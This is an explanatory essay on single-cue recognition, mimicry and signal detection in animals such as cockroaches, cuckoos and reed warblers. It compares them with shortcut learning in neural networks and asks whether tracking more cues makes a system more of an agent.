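# Single-cue recognition, mimicry and shortcut learning: do more cues make an AI system more of an agent?

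## What are detection systems, robust tracking and shortcuts?

Animals recognise mates, predators, food and their own young by signs such as a colour, a smell or a movement of the air. Some species rely on a single sign, and other species benefit by imitating it, which biologists call mimicry. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind most present-day AI, have a similar weakness, which researchers call shortcut learning. They often learn to rely on a feature that merely accompanies the right answer in their training examples, and they fail when it no longer does. Both subjects bear on the question, from the philosophy of mind, of whether a system that can recognise the same thing in several ways instead of one is more of an agent, something that acts for goals of its own, or is only harder to fool.

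When a toad strikes at a cockroach, its head pushes a gust of air forward. Fine hairs on the cockroach's body detect the gust, and if the gust has the right speed and acceleration, the cockroach turns away and runs. It doesn't have to see or smell the toad. The philosopher David Spurrett notes in *The Natural History of Desire* (2015) that a person swinging a magazine can trigger the same response.

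Laboratory rats in one experiment found their way through a maze by smelling the paint on the walls, though they had seemed to be using subtle differences of colour. This was surprising because a rat's retina supports crude colour vision at best. Once the researchers controlled for smell, the apparent ability disappeared. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) recount this anecdote in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. Nicholas Rawlins told it to one of them in the early 1990s and confirmed it by email in 2019.

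A cue is a feature that an animal or a network can sense and use to judge something that it cannot sense directly. The cockroach and the rats both relied on one. The cockroach used the gust that accompanies a toad. The rats used the smell of the paint, which indicated the way through the maze as reliably as the colour did until the researchers changed the conditions. A cockroach that runs from a harmless draught has made a mistake and wasted effort. The rats wasted no effort by following the smell, but the researchers were wrong about what the rats had learned.

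### One cue or many, one response or many

The terms used to describe the cockroach come from the philosopher Kim Sterelny. In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), he tries to show how something like human belief could have evolved from much simpler machinery. He started from Peter Godfrey-Smith's (1996) view, as quoted by Spurrett, that "the function of cognition is to enable the agent to deal with environmental complexity". On this view, animals that can think respond better to surroundings that vary.

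Sterelny's simplest case is the detection system, a mechanism that links one specific cue to one specific response, as when the gust sets off the run. Ants dispose of their dead in the same way. A decaying corpse gives off oleic acid, and an ant that detects the acid carries the corpse out of the nest. *Decoupled Representation* (2005), a blog post on Sterelny's book, uses the ant to explain a point made by the philosopher Ruth Millikan. Human minds keep beliefs, which represent how things are, separate from desires, which represent how we want them to be. In the ant, a single state means both "here is a corpse" and "get rid of it".

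Detection systems take few resources to build and run, but it is unclear whether any animal has one in the strict sense. Spurrett observes that some of Sterelny's own examples involve animals that are more flexible than the definition allows. Even the cockroach uses touch as well as wind to guide its escape. Spurrett still keeps the notion as an idealisation, which seems fair, because it marks one end of a scale that real animals can come close to without reaching.

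How well such a mechanism works for an animal depends on its environment. Sterelny calls an environment transparent when it has "simple and reliable correspondences between sensory cues and functional properties", so that what the animal senses is a good guide to what matters to it. In a translucent environment, the same cue can come from things that matter to the animal in different ways, or things that matter in the same way can produce different cues. If everyday draughts had the same speed and acceleration as the gust from a striking toad, the cockroach's environment would be translucent with respect to toads. Sterelny calls an environment hostile when other organisms cause the confusion because they benefit from it, as camouflaged predators and prey do.

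On Spurrett's account, Sterelny claims that selection will favour something better than a detection system only if the benefits of finer control outweigh the drawbacks and the lineage has the means to build it. Translucent surroundings therefore need not produce cleverer animals. An animal can also go on making mistakes indefinitely if they do little enough harm.

Where improving a detection system pays, the improvement can be to its input or its output. Robust tracking improves the input: the animal registers the same thing by several cues instead of one. Sterelny's example is the reed warbler, which uses an egg's size, colour and shape, and whether a cuckoo has been about, to decide whether to throw the egg out. Response breadth, the range of behaviours that one registered fact can help to guide, improves the output. Sterelny's example here is the vervet monkey, which may hide, get ready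 to fight or just become more alert when it recognises a martial eagle, depending on what else is going on. *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition* (Papineau, 2004) contrasts the monkey with the frog, which responds to the sight of a fly only by turning its head and snapping with its tongue. The frog uses separate visual information to avoid obstacles, and separate information again to jump away from looming threats. Damage to its visual system can remove one of these abilities and spare another. So the frog has no general-purpose representation of a fly being over there. A person who knows that there is a fly in the kitchen can use that fact to guide many different actions, such as swatting it, covering the butter or opening a window.

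Unlike the frog, the person has what Sterelny calls a decoupled representation, an internal state that tracks some part of the world but does "not have the function of controlling particular behaviors". Beliefs are the familiar example. Sterelny describes true beliefs as "fuel for success", a store of information that helps with many actions and isn't tied to any one of them. Stich (2004), whose questions to Sterelny in *Some Questions from the Not-So-Hostile World* are largely sceptical, credits him with being the first to distinguish clearly between states of this sort and states that exist to control one behaviour.

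Commentators differ slightly on whether Sterelny thinks a decoupled representation needs both robust tracking and response breadth, or only response breadth. In Spurrett's summary, an animal has decoupled representation when it has both. But *Decoupled Representation* quotes Sterelny as writing that it is "nothing but very broad-banded response", which doesn't mention the number of cues. According to the same post, Sterelny grants that an animal could in principle form decoupled representations from a single cue, but thinks evolution is unlikely to produce such an animal, because tracking by one cue is rather unreliable and beliefs need to be reliable. A false belief can spoil every action that draws on it, whereas a false alarm in a detection system spoils only one kind of action.

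The scheme has two separate steps, from one cue to many and from one response to many, and an animal could take either without the other. The reed warbler uses many cues to make one decision, whether to keep the egg or throw it out. A hotel guest who hears a fire bell at night is an example of the reverse. He has only one cue, and it is unreliable because most fire bells are false alarms, but he can leave by the stairs, wake his children, ring the front desk, or go back to sleep.

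The blog post goes further and argues that response breadth and decoupling tend to occur together but are not the same by definition. An animal might choose among many behaviours, each triggered by its own immediate stimulus, without having any decoupled representation. Another might consult a long memory of its surroundings to make a single yes-or-no choice. The argument looks sound. If many cues, many responses and belief-like states occur together in animals, they do so because of what natural selection favours. They need not occur together in machines, since an engineer can build a device with a dozen sensors and one switch.

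Christensen (2009), in *The decoupled representation theory of the evolution of cognition*, argues that decoupled representation as Sterelny defines it is ubiquitous among multicellular animals and fails to capture belief. Walmsley (2022) defends Sterelny against this charge. The distinction between adding cues and adding responses is useful whoever is right.

### How a network learns, and how it can learn the wrong thing

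A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers in it, its weights. Give it a photograph, in the form of a long list of pixel values, and it returns a score for each of the labels it can choose from, say "cow" and "camel". At first the weights are random and so are the answers. To train it, engineers collect photographs that already carry the right label. The network produces its scores for a photograph, and a formula known as the loss turns the gap between the scores and the right label into one number, large for a bad answer and small for a good one. The training program then works out, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this over the whole collection, usually many times. What it is trying to make small is the average loss

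L(θ) = (1/N) · Σᵢ ℓ( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

where N is the number of examples, xᵢ is one photograph, yᵢ is its label, θ stands for all the weights, f for the network and ℓ for the loss on that one example.

The formula contains pictures and labels, but nothing about what makes a cow a cow. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, illustrates this with a network that has to sort photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. The network receives the images and labels, but no instruction to classify by the bird. If most of the waterbirds are on water, a network that classifies by the water will get most of the answers right and have a low loss.

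Here the water is a feature, which in machine learning means any property of the input, from the brightness of a single pixel to the colour of a wing. A feature that the network uses to reach an answer has the same role as a cue does for an animal.

To find out whether a network has learned anything beyond the examples themselves, engineers usually split their pictures at random into a training set, which they use to train the network, and a test set, which they hold back. Because the split is random, both sets come from the same distribution, which means roughly that the same kinds of picture turn up in both, equally often and with the same labels. Good results on the test set therefore show only that the network can handle new pictures of the same kinds. To find out how it handles a distribution shift, a change between the conditions of training and the conditions of use, engineers need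 an out-of-distribution test, with pictures that differ systematically from the training set. A network is robust to the extent that it keeps up its performance under such a shift, or when somebody tries to deceive it.

Geirhos and colleagues built a toy example to show the difference. They trained a small three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the shapes appeared in other places, its performance fell to random guessing, because it had learned to use their location instead of their shape.

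At least three rules would have solved the training set. The network could have classified the pictures by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller than the stars. Tests on similar pictures can't distinguish these rules, and nothing in the training set favored the one the network's designers intended. Geirhos and colleagues sort rules by the conditions under which they work. Some fail on the training set itself. Others work on the training set but fail on new pictures of the same kind, which is called overfitting. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on both but fails when conditions change. The intended solution works in all three cases.

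Geirhos and colleagues admit that which solution counts as "intended" depends on the observer. People tend to sort stars and moons by shape, but nothing in the pictures requires it.

The same thing happens outside toy examples. One network was trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals, but did surprisingly badly on scans from hospitals outside its training data. As Geirhos and colleagues recount, it had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token visible in the image, but had learned little about pneumonia. Some hospitals had more pneumonia than others, so the network could guess fairly well from the hospital alone.

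The token is a spurious feature, meaning an input feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but does not define it. In the survey's more formal definition, some subset of the input features is relevant to the task as people intend it, and any correlation between the right answer and a feature outside that subset is spurious. Even a feature that matches the answer in every training example can be spurious. The correlation can also exist outside the data. Waterbirds really do spend more time on water than landbirds do, whereas a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures would be a product of how somebody collected them. If the task were to sort the pictures by habitat, the water would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one.

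A spurious feature in the data is only an opportunity. It becomes a shortcut when the network relies on it.

Machine-learning researchers themselves compare networks with animals. Geirhos and colleagues tell the story of the rats to make this comparison, and they note that comparative psychologists call what the rats did unintended cue learning. In an abstract titled *Unintended cue learning*, researchers ask whether the unexpected failures of networks have the same cause, and report that networks are indeed "highly prone to picking up on subtle unintended cues". Others speak of Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to have learned to understand human language. Careful examination showed that Hans was reading slight changes in the questioner's face, and he could not answer when he could not see it. His case is better evidence than that of the rats, which relies on a private communication.

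### Many cues, one label

Suppose an engineer now retrains the star-and-moon network on better pictures, so that it weighs outline, corners and proportions together and no longer fails when one of them is hard to make out. The network has moved from using one cue to what Sterelny calls robust tracking, and it is also more robust in the engineer's sense. It still responds only by returning "star" or "moon", though the people who read the label may respond to it in many ways.

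Accounts differ on what it takes to be an agent, that is, to act for goals of one's own. *Decoupled Representation* ties agency to practical reasoning, meaning thoughts of the form "if I do this, I can get that". A creature can reason this way only if it can identify a thing without automatically responding to it. By that standard, the retrained network is no more of an agent than before, because its new cues only help it identify things.

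Christensen describes human agency as what Sterelny ultimately wants to explain, and robust tracking is a stage on the way there. It might be more than a stage. Perhaps nothing can track an object through every change of light, place and disguise without learning a good deal about how the world works, and that knowledge could serve other purposes. Or perhaps adding cues, however many, only reduces a system's mistakes. The question is whether a system that goes from one cue to many gains any agency if it still has only one response.

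## When is one cue enough?

The cockroach can make two kinds of error. It can run when there is no toad (a false positive, or false alarm), or it can stay where it is while a toad strikes (a false negative, or miss). These errors are rarely equally harmful. A false alarm uses some energy and interrupts feeding for a few seconds, while a miss can be fatal.

Sterelny argued from this that natural selection can favour the more error-prone of two mechanisms, so long as it "makes cheap rather than expensive errors". Psychologists call this idea error management theory. As McKay and Efferson describe it, when one type of error is consistently more harmful, selection favours behaviour that avoids it, even if the total number of errors goes up.

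Autzen (2017), in *Error management, reliability and cognitive evolution*, objects that which mechanism does better depends on how often each situation comes up, as well as on how bad each kind of error is. The base rate of predators, for example, is the share of occasions on which one is present.

### Costs and base rates

Write p for the base rate, m for the share of predators that the animal misses, and f for the share of safe occasions on which it flees anyway. In Autzen's model, the average payoff of a mechanism is then

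W = p · [ (1 − m) · V₁₁ + m · V₁₂ ] + (1 − p) · [ f · V₂₁ + (1 − f) · V₂₂ ]

Each V is the payoff, in survival and offspring, of one outcome. V₁₁ is for fleeing when a predator is present, V₁₂ for staying put when one is present, V₂₁ for fleeing when there is none, and V₂₂ for staying put when there is none. The formula assumes that each animal runs into predators independently of the others. For a danger that hits the whole population at once, such as a flood, Autzen averages the logarithms of the payoffs instead, and the base rate still matters.

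Autzen compares two mechanisms. Mechanism 1 has 5% false alarms and 10% misses, and mechanism 2 has 10% false alarms and 5% misses. Both correct responses pay 1, a miss pays 0.1 and a false alarm 0.5. If a predator is there half the time, mechanism 1 earns

0.5 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1) + 0.5 × (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 1) = 0.943

and the same sum for mechanism 2 gives 0.953. Mechanism 2 wins, as Sterelny would expect, because its extra mistakes are the cheap ones. If a predator is there only 1% of the time, mechanism 1 wins by 0.974 to 0.950, although no payoff has changed. Mechanism 2 now has very few misses to prevent and a great many chances to give a false alarm. With these payoffs the two are level when predators are there about 36% of the time.

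So an error that does little harm each time can still do more harm overall if the occasion for it comes up often enough. Autzen calls neglecting this the base-rate fallacy, and notes that Sterelny's claim holds if predators are present exactly half the time. Autzen may be reading the claim as a necessary and sufficient condition, when Sterelny wrote only that selection "can" favour the mechanism with more errors. Even so, working out which mechanism selection will favour requires the base rate.

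Adding two animals that ignore their senses altogether makes the effect plainer. These rows follow from the same formula and payoffs.

| Behaviour | Predator there half the time | Predator there 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism 1 (fewer false alarms) | 0.943 | 0.974 |
| Mechanism 2 (fewer misses) | 0.953 | 0.950 |
| Always flee | 0.750 | 0.505 |
| Never flee | 0.550 | 0.991 |

When predators are that rare, an animal with no detector does better than an animal with either mechanism. This result depends on Autzen's rather high penalty for a false alarm, which is half the value of a quiet moment. With a lower penalty, having the detector would again be better than having none.

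Base rates also determine how many of an animal's alarms are real. The philosopher Marc Artiga suggested that most of the time cockroaches probably run when there is no predator. Autzen checks this with Bayes' theorem, using the error rates of mechanism 1, which misses 10% of toads and gives a false alarm on 5% of the occasions without one. At a base rate of 1%, a toad is there on 100 of 10,000 occasions, and the cockroach runs on 90 of them. It also runs on 495 of the other 9,900. So 90 of its 585 runs, or 15%, are from a toad (Autzen's paper has 16%). That share rises to half at a base rate of about 5%, and to 95% at a base rate of one half. Nobody measured these error rates in cockroaches, so the calculation shows only that Artiga could easily be right.

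A detector can be worth having even if most of its alarms are false. At a base rate of 4%, more than half of the cockroach's runs would be needless, but with Autzen's payoffs it would still do better than a cockroach that never ran.

### The acceptance threshold

In the example, each mechanism had fixed error rates. In practice, an animal senses something that varies in strength, such as the speed of a gust, and responds when the strength passes a threshold. Signal detection theory is a mathematical method for working out where that threshold should be.

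Ruiz-Raya and Soler (2020), in *Signal detection and optimal acceptance thresholds in avian brood parasite–host systems*, apply signal detection theory to birds whose nests may contain a cuckoo's egg. The host compares each egg with a learned or inherited template of its own eggs. Its own eggs mostly differ less from the template than foreign eggs do, but the two ranges overlap. The host rejects any egg that differs from the template by more than a certain amount, called the acceptance threshold. A strict threshold leads it to reject some of its own eggs (false alarms), while a permissive one leads it to accept some of the cuckoo's (misses). Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. To make fewer of both, the host has to reduce the overlap, for instance by seeing colour better or checking another cue.

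A model by Turner, Morgan and Griffiths (2024), in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, gives the best threshold exactly. They describe a jellyfish that feels touches which may or may not come from a predator. The strength of a touch follows a bell curve centred on 0 when there is no predator and on y when there is one, so y measures how well the animal's senses separate the two cases. The jellyfish flees when the touch is stronger than a threshold t. Setting the slope of its average payoff to zero gives

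t = y/2 + (1/y) · ln R,  where R = [ (1 − p) · (V₂₂ − V₂₁) ] / [ p · (V₁₁ − V₁₂) ]

R is the ratio of the weights given to the two mistakes. Each mistake is weighted by how much harm it does and how often the occasion for it arises. If the weights are equal, R is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the best threshold is halfway between the two curves. If false alarms have the greater weight, the best threshold is higher.

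With Autzen's payoffs and y = 2, an animal that meets predators half the time should flee from 90% of them and also flee on 24% of safe occasions. If predators are present only 1% of the time, the same animal should flee from 16% of them and will almost never flee when there is no predator. An observer might wrongly conclude that it can hardly detect predators, though its senses haven't changed.

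The same formula helps explain a prediction in Rodriguez-Girones and Lotem (1999), *How to detect a cuckoo egg*. In their model, hosts should reject more eggs as parasitism becomes more common and as the parasite's mimicry gets worse, but they should reject their own eggs by mistake only when the mimicry is moderately good. Suppose that R is 3, so that losing its own eggs is the host's main concern. When the parasite's eggs look very different (y = 5), the threshold can lie far from both curves, and the host loses about 0.3% of its own eggs. At y = 1.5 it loses about 7%. When the mimicry is nearly perfect (y = 0.2), the best threshold is so high that the host keeps every egg, including the parasite's. A host that accepts a cuckoo's egg may therefore have a good decision rule. Stokke, Takasu and colleagues used a related model to calculate how common parasitism must be before hosts that reject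 eggs do better than hosts that accept them all, given how much eggs vary within and between clutches.

The biologist H. Kern Reeve had already set out the general theory in 1989, for animals that must tell desirable individuals from undesirable ones. His six models cover animals that guard something, such as a nest, and animals that search for something, such as a mate. In all of them, the best threshold for accepting another individual depends on how often the animal meets each kind and how serious each kind of mistake is. For example, when nectar is plentiful, a honeybee hive loses less to robbers, and its bees let in more nest-mates and more strangers. If the bees had become better or worse at telling the two apart, the acceptance rates for nest-mates and strangers would have moved in opposite directions.

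Scharf, Suarez and colleagues (2020), in *The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models*, reviewed 361 papers that cite Reeve's article. Only 45 used his models to make a prediction in advance. About four-fifths of those found what the models predicted, 9% found something else and the rest had mixed results. This is decent support, but Reeve co-wrote the review, about three-quarters of the tests concerned the same one of his six models, and none tested the model of repeated searching. Some results are also hard to fit to the models. For example, paper wasps living with a parasitic wasp made more mistakes of both kinds, which no shift in a threshold can explain. Scharf and colleagues suggest that the parasite may interfere with the wasps' ability to discriminate.

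*The erroneous signals of detection theory*, by Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues, shows that more predators can make prey slower to flee, whereas the standard theory predicts that they should always make prey quicker. This can happen when the level of danger applies to the animal's later decisions as well as its present one. One possible reason is that fleeing protects the animal's future, which may be short anyway where predators are everywhere. The simple formula is safest for decisions that are more or less independent of others.

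### Adding a second cue

In this invented example, a host bird can check an egg for two features, cue A and cue B. Each cue appears on 90% of the host's own eggs and 10% of ordinary foreign eggs, and the two cues occur independently within each kind of egg. A mimic's eggs show cue A as often as the host's own eggs do, but cue B only as often as ordinary foreign eggs do. The table gives the share of each kind of egg that the host would keep under four rules.

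| Host keeps an egg if it has | Own eggs | Ordinary foreign eggs | Mimic's eggs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue A | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Cue B | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Both cues | 81% | 1% | 9% |
| At least one cue | 99% | 19% | 91% |

A host that relies on cue A alone has no defence against the mimic. If it requires both cues, it keeps only 9% of the mimic's eggs, but it throws out 19% of its own instead of 10%. In a nest of five of its own eggs, it loses nearly one on average, instead of half of one.

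Whether a second cue is worth using depends again on how much harm each error does and how common foreign eggs are. Per hundred eggs of each kind, the stricter rule keeps out 81 more of the mimic's eggs but loses nine more of the host's own. If raising a mimic does the host as much harm as losing one egg, the stricter rule is worth using once mimic eggs make up more than a tenth of those the host has to judge. If it does as much harm as losing four, which is possible where the parasite's chick kills the rest of the brood, the threshold falls to one egg in 37. If none of the foreign eggs are mimics, the stricter rule keeps out only nine more of them per hundred, the same as the number of its own the host loses. If both errors then do equal harm, foreign eggs would have to outnumber the host's own before a second cue was worth using.

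Most of the improvement comes from using cue B, though, not from having two cues. A host that judged by cue B alone would keep only 10% of the mimic's eggs and lose no more of its own than before. Godfrey-Smith considers this kind of choice in the chapter *The signal detection model* (1996), where he stops taking the animal's cue as given and asks which available cue is best for a given problem. Switching cues demands less of the host than adding one, as long as the mimic doesn't change. If the mimic then copies cue B instead, the host is fooled as often as it was before. A host that requires both cues can be fooled regularly only by a mimic that has copied both.

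If the mimic manages that, the second cue only hurts the host. The mimic's eggs pass the test 81% of the time, as often as the host's own. The stricter rule removes nine more eggs per hundred of each kind, and the host could get the same result by throwing out eggs at random.

The sums change when the cues are correlated, and the effect depends on which eggs show the correlation. Suppose that a single pigment produces both cues on the host's own eggs, so that every egg with A also has B. The host can then require both cues and still keep 90% of its own eggs. But if the same pigment colours the foreign eggs, any foreign egg with A will also have B, so requiring B excludes no more of them. A mimic that evolved the pigment to match A would also have B. The host needs a second cue that goes with the first on its own eggs but not on other birds' eggs.

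Requiring a second cue also need not make a host reject many of its own eggs. If each cue appeared on 99% of them, requiring both would exclude at most 2%. Something like this may happen in the zitting cisticola, a small African warbler whose eggs fall into distinct types. *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism* (Dixit, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this bird checks three weakly correlated features and rarely rejects its own eggs or accepts a parasite's.

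### Paying for the senses

Using another cue can mean losing an egg, and the animal also has to grow and run whatever senses the cue. A blowfly's retina alone uses 8% of the fly's energy, according to Turner and colleagues. In their model, better senses carry a penalty whether or not they lead to a better decision, and an animal that has them competes with animals that use no information at all. For example, a jellyfish could swim briskly all the time, and other species grow a shell or make themselves poisonous.

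In this model, the senses and the threshold evolve together, so each can partly compensate for the other. A mutant with very poor senses can still spread if its threshold makes it avoid the more harmful mistake. After that, selection improves the senses according to the total harm from the two mistakes, and shifts the threshold according to the difference in harm between them. This can produce animals with excellent senses that flee at almost anything. It can also make similar populations evolve in opposite directions. When predators become deadlier, a population with fairly good senses evolves better ones, while a population with poor senses may lose them and rely on a defence that needs no information.

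Turner and colleagues don't model the number of cues, but a second cue is one way of raising y, so their formula can be used to calculate its benefit. Suppose that each cue alone gives y = 2, that the two are independent, and that the animal combines them optimally. Together they multiply the separation, y, by the square root of 2, to about 2.8. With Autzen's payoffs, if predators are present half the time, the animal's average payoff is 0.75 with no cues, 0.90 with one and 0.95 with two. If predators are present 1% of the time, the averages are 0.991, 0.992 and 0.994.

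If building and running each cue meant a loss of 0.01, the animal in the dangerous place should have both cues and the one in the safe place should have neither. If the loss were 0.1 per cue, the animal in the dangerous place should have exactly one. A single cue is therefore the better design when it already prevents most of the serious mistakes and the few that remain would cause a smaller loss than adding a second cue. This changes when a mimic copies the cue, because the mistakes it prevented return, and a further cue can be worth far more than it would be against ordinary confusion.

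These calculations assume that the animal uses what it registers for only one behaviour. Sterelny conjectured that once an animal can use the same information for many kinds of behaviour, there is no longer a reason to prefer one kind of error, and selection favours whatever is more reliable. Autzen finds only partial support for this. In a version of the model where an alarmed animal usually flees but sometimes does something else, depending on what else it knows, a mechanism with fewer misses still does better if it doesn't produce more false alarms. But the advantage is smaller than in an animal that always flees when alarmed. If the animal fled on 80% of alarms and on 10% of occasions without one, preventing a miss would be worth only 70% as much. If its behaviour didn't depend on the alarm at all, a more reliable mechanism would give it no advantage.

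This result counts less against Sterelny than it seems to, because the model covers a single problem, whether to avoid a predator, whereas a belief serves many. In the safe place above, a second cue added less than 0.003 to the payoff, too little to make up for the 0.01 deducted for using it. If ten separate decisions of the same value all drew on that cue, it would add about 0.026, well over the deduction. An animal that puts one fact to many uses therefore has a reason to track it by several cues. But tracking a fact by several cues doesn't imply that the animal puts it to many uses, since the reed warbler uses several cues for a single decision.

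## How do mimics exploit recognition by one cue, and how do their victims respond?

Reed warblers check several cues before they throw out an egg, yet many still raise a cuckoo. The common cuckoo is a brood parasite, a bird that lays its eggs in other birds' nests and leaves the hosts to rear the young. Soon after hatching, the cuckoo chick pushes the hosts' eggs or chicks out of the nest. It then grows up alone, and the warblers keep feeding it even when it is much bigger than they are.

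Mimicry involves a mimic, a model species that the mimic resembles, and a receiver that it deceives. Here the cuckoo is the mimic, and the reed warbler is both the model species and the receiver. This limits how the warbler can defend itself, because if it stopped responding to begging, it would be safe from cuckoo chicks but its own chicks would starve.

### One chick that sounds like a brood

A single cuckoo chick gets about as much food from reed warblers as a whole brood of young warblers does. In *Nestling cuckoos, Cuculus canorus, exploit hosts with begging calls*, Davies, Kilner and Noble (1998) first tested whether the cuckoo's size was the reason. They replaced the warblers' brood with a single blackbird or song thrush chick, which is about as big as a young cuckoo. The warblers brought it less food than they brought a cuckoo, and about as much as they brought a single chick of their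 own.

The cuckoo's calls matter more. A lone warbler chick calls about 0.3 times a second, a whole brood about 3.6 times, and one cuckoo about 5.6 times. Blackbird and thrush chicks call only about once a second. When Davies and colleagues put a loudspeaker beside the blackbird or thrush chick and played the calls of a cuckoo or a warbler brood, the hosts brought as much food as they would for a cuckoo. To check whether any extra noise had this effect, they also played recordings to ordinary warbler broods. The parents brought more food when they heard a cuckoo or a brood, but not when they heard a single warbler chick.

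The cuckoo chick also calls faster as it ages. According to The Sound Approach's *Gökotta*, at one week old it calls as often as four warbler chicks, and at two weeks as often as eight.

Kilner, Noble and Davies (1999), in *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication*, found that warbler parents combine two cues when deciding how much to feed their chicks, the chicks' calls and the sight of their brightly coloured open mouths, or gapes. The cuckoo has only one gape to show, and it makes up for this by calling more.

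The warblers use two cues, but the cuckoo still deceives them because of how they combine those cues. Suppose, as a simplification, that parents add the two, and that a normal brood scores 1 for its calls and 1 for its gapes, for a total of 2. The cuckoo's calls score 5.6/3.6, or about 1.56, so its gape needs to score only 0.44 for it to get a full ration. If the parents instead fed according to the weaker cue, the same chick would get less than half a ration. The host in the earlier example, which kept an egg only if it had both cues, was much harder to exploit because a mimic could not make up for a missing cue with more of the other.

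Adding the cues is still a reasonable way to feed one's own young, because each is an imperfect guide to hunger. A chick that the parent can hear but not see may need food as badly as the rest, and a parent that required both cues would sometimes let it go hungry.

The chick of Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo exploits the visual cue by imitating the sight of missing nestmates, rather than their sound as the common cuckoo does. It has a patch of bare yellow skin under each wing, about the same colour as the inside of its mouth, and it raises and shakes its wings when a foster parent arrives. The hosts sometimes try to put food into the patch. Keita Tanaka and Keisuke Ueda, who studied the bird in Japan, reported in 2005 that hosts brought food less often when they darkened the patches.

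Some fireflies also use mimicry, in their case to catch prey. A male of the North American genus *Photinus* flies at night, flashing in a pattern specific to his species. A female of his species answers from the ground after a fixed delay, which in *Photinus pyralis* is about two seconds, and he flies towards her. Females of another genus, *Photuris*, prey on these males by answering with the right delay. The biologist James Lloyd found that some *Photuris* females can vary their answers to attract males of several species. A male that ignored every answer would be safe from *Photuris* but would never mate, so, like the warbler, he has to respond to the signal that the mimic imitates.

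### Supernormal stimuli

Some animals respond more strongly to an exaggerated version of a cue, called a supernormal stimulus, than to the natural one. In an example from Niko Tinbergen, an oystercatcher tries to incubate a giant artificial egg rather than its own.

Such a response could evolve because selection can adjust an animal's response only over the range of stimuli its ancestors met. If no oystercatcher ever laid a giant egg, "prefer the larger egg" worked as well as a more complicated rule with an upper limit. Likewise, the jellyfish in the previous section, which fled from any touch above a threshold, would flee from a touch far stronger than any predator's.

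A cuckoo chick calls faster than a whole brood of warblers, but the warblers feed it only about as much as a normal brood. The extra calling compensates for the chick having one gape to show instead of several. Its display as a whole is therefore less impressive than its calls alone, and it would be misleading to describe the cuckoo as irresistible.

*The red gape of the nestling cuckoo* (Nobel, Davies and colleagues, 1999) reports that robins, dunnocks and reed warblers gave their own chicks no more food when researchers reddened the chicks' mouths. The experiment tested biologists' earlier assumption that the cuckoo's bright red mouth was also a supernormal stimulus. An exaggerated feature has no effect if the receiver doesn't use that feature or already responds to it as strongly as it can.

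Exaggerated calls don't work on every host either. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* (2025) reports that such calls reduced parental care in a host that the parasite seldom uses. Yet the same paper cites work in which common cuckoo calls increased feeding by red-winged blackbirds, North American birds that common cuckoos do not parasitise. *Great Spotted Cuckoo Fledglings Often Receive Feedings from Other Magpie Adults* describes young cuckoos that had left the nest and begged from magpies in general. Magpies other than the foster parents provided 43% of the observed feedings. Habit can't explain why these magpies fed the cuckoos, because they had not raised them.

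### Which features of an egg do hosts use?

Hosts are usually harder to fool with eggs. In one of the best-studied examples, Claire Spottiswoode and Martin Stevens (2010) used a mathematical model of bird vision to compare the eggs of the African cuckoo-finch and the small birds it parasitises, as the hosts would see them. According to the summary in *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?* (Yan, Wang and Liang, 2025), differences in four traits predicted rejection: colour, the size of the markings, how they were spread over the shell, and how much one size of marking predominated. The hosts' and parasites' eggs also differed most in these traits.

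That match makes sense for both sides, because a host does best to check the features that the parasite has copied badly, and a parasite does best to improve the features that the host checks. Each improvement makes a cue less useful to the host, which may then need another. Biologists call this an arms race, and it helps explain why hosts with a long history of parasitism often check several features.

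*Contrasting effects of egg size and appearance on egg recognition* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes an old experiment by the biologist Stephen Rothstein that shows one way of combining the features. Rothstein gave American robins artificial eggs that differed from their own in one or more of three features: size, colour and spotting. The robins rejected eggs that differed in at least two. A later repetition confirmed most of this but found that size mattered less than the other two features.

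A two-out-of-three rule avoids much of the loss that came with requiring two cues out of two. In the earlier invented example, where each cue appeared on 90% of the host's own eggs and 10% of ordinary foreign ones, a host that required both cues kept 81% of its own eggs and 1% of the foreign ones. With a third cue of the same quality, and a rule of keeping any egg that has at least two, it would keep

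0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

or 97% of its own eggs, and only 3% of ordinary foreign ones. It would keep 17% of the eggs of a mimic that had copied one cue, and 83% once the mimic had copied two. Compared with a host that requires two cues out of two, this host loses far fewer of its own eggs but keeps slightly more ordinary foreign ones. Compared with a host that checks only one cue, it makes fewer mistakes of both kinds. A mimic still has to copy two features to do well.

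Other hosts seem to depend heavily on one feature. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Egg Spots Are Important Cues for Egg Recognition in Barn Swallows*, added one foreign egg to each of 100 nests in one part of Hainan Island, in southern China, and 22 in another. Some eggs were plain white, and some had dark red spots drawn on with a marker pen, like the spots on a swallow's own eggs. The swallows rejected spotted eggs less often in both places. They rejected round eggs more often than the others, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance, so the study is only weak evidence that shape doesn't matter. The effect of spots was itself only just significant in the smaller population.

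Even a bird that rejects many foreign eggs may be following a crude rule. Hanley, Grim and colleagues (2017), in *Egg discrimination along a gradient of natural variation in eggshell coloration*, painted artificial eggs in colours from blue-green to brown, the natural range of birds' eggs, and put one in each of 52 American robin nests and 82 European blackbird nests. The robins rejected about 78% of the eggs that were browner than their own and under 1% of the bluer ones. For the blackbirds, the figures were 87% and 66%. If the hosts had compared each egg with their own and rejected any that differed too much, they should have rejected very blue eggs as readily as very brown ones. A second range of colours, from green to purple, which real eggs don't have, did not predict rejection by either species.

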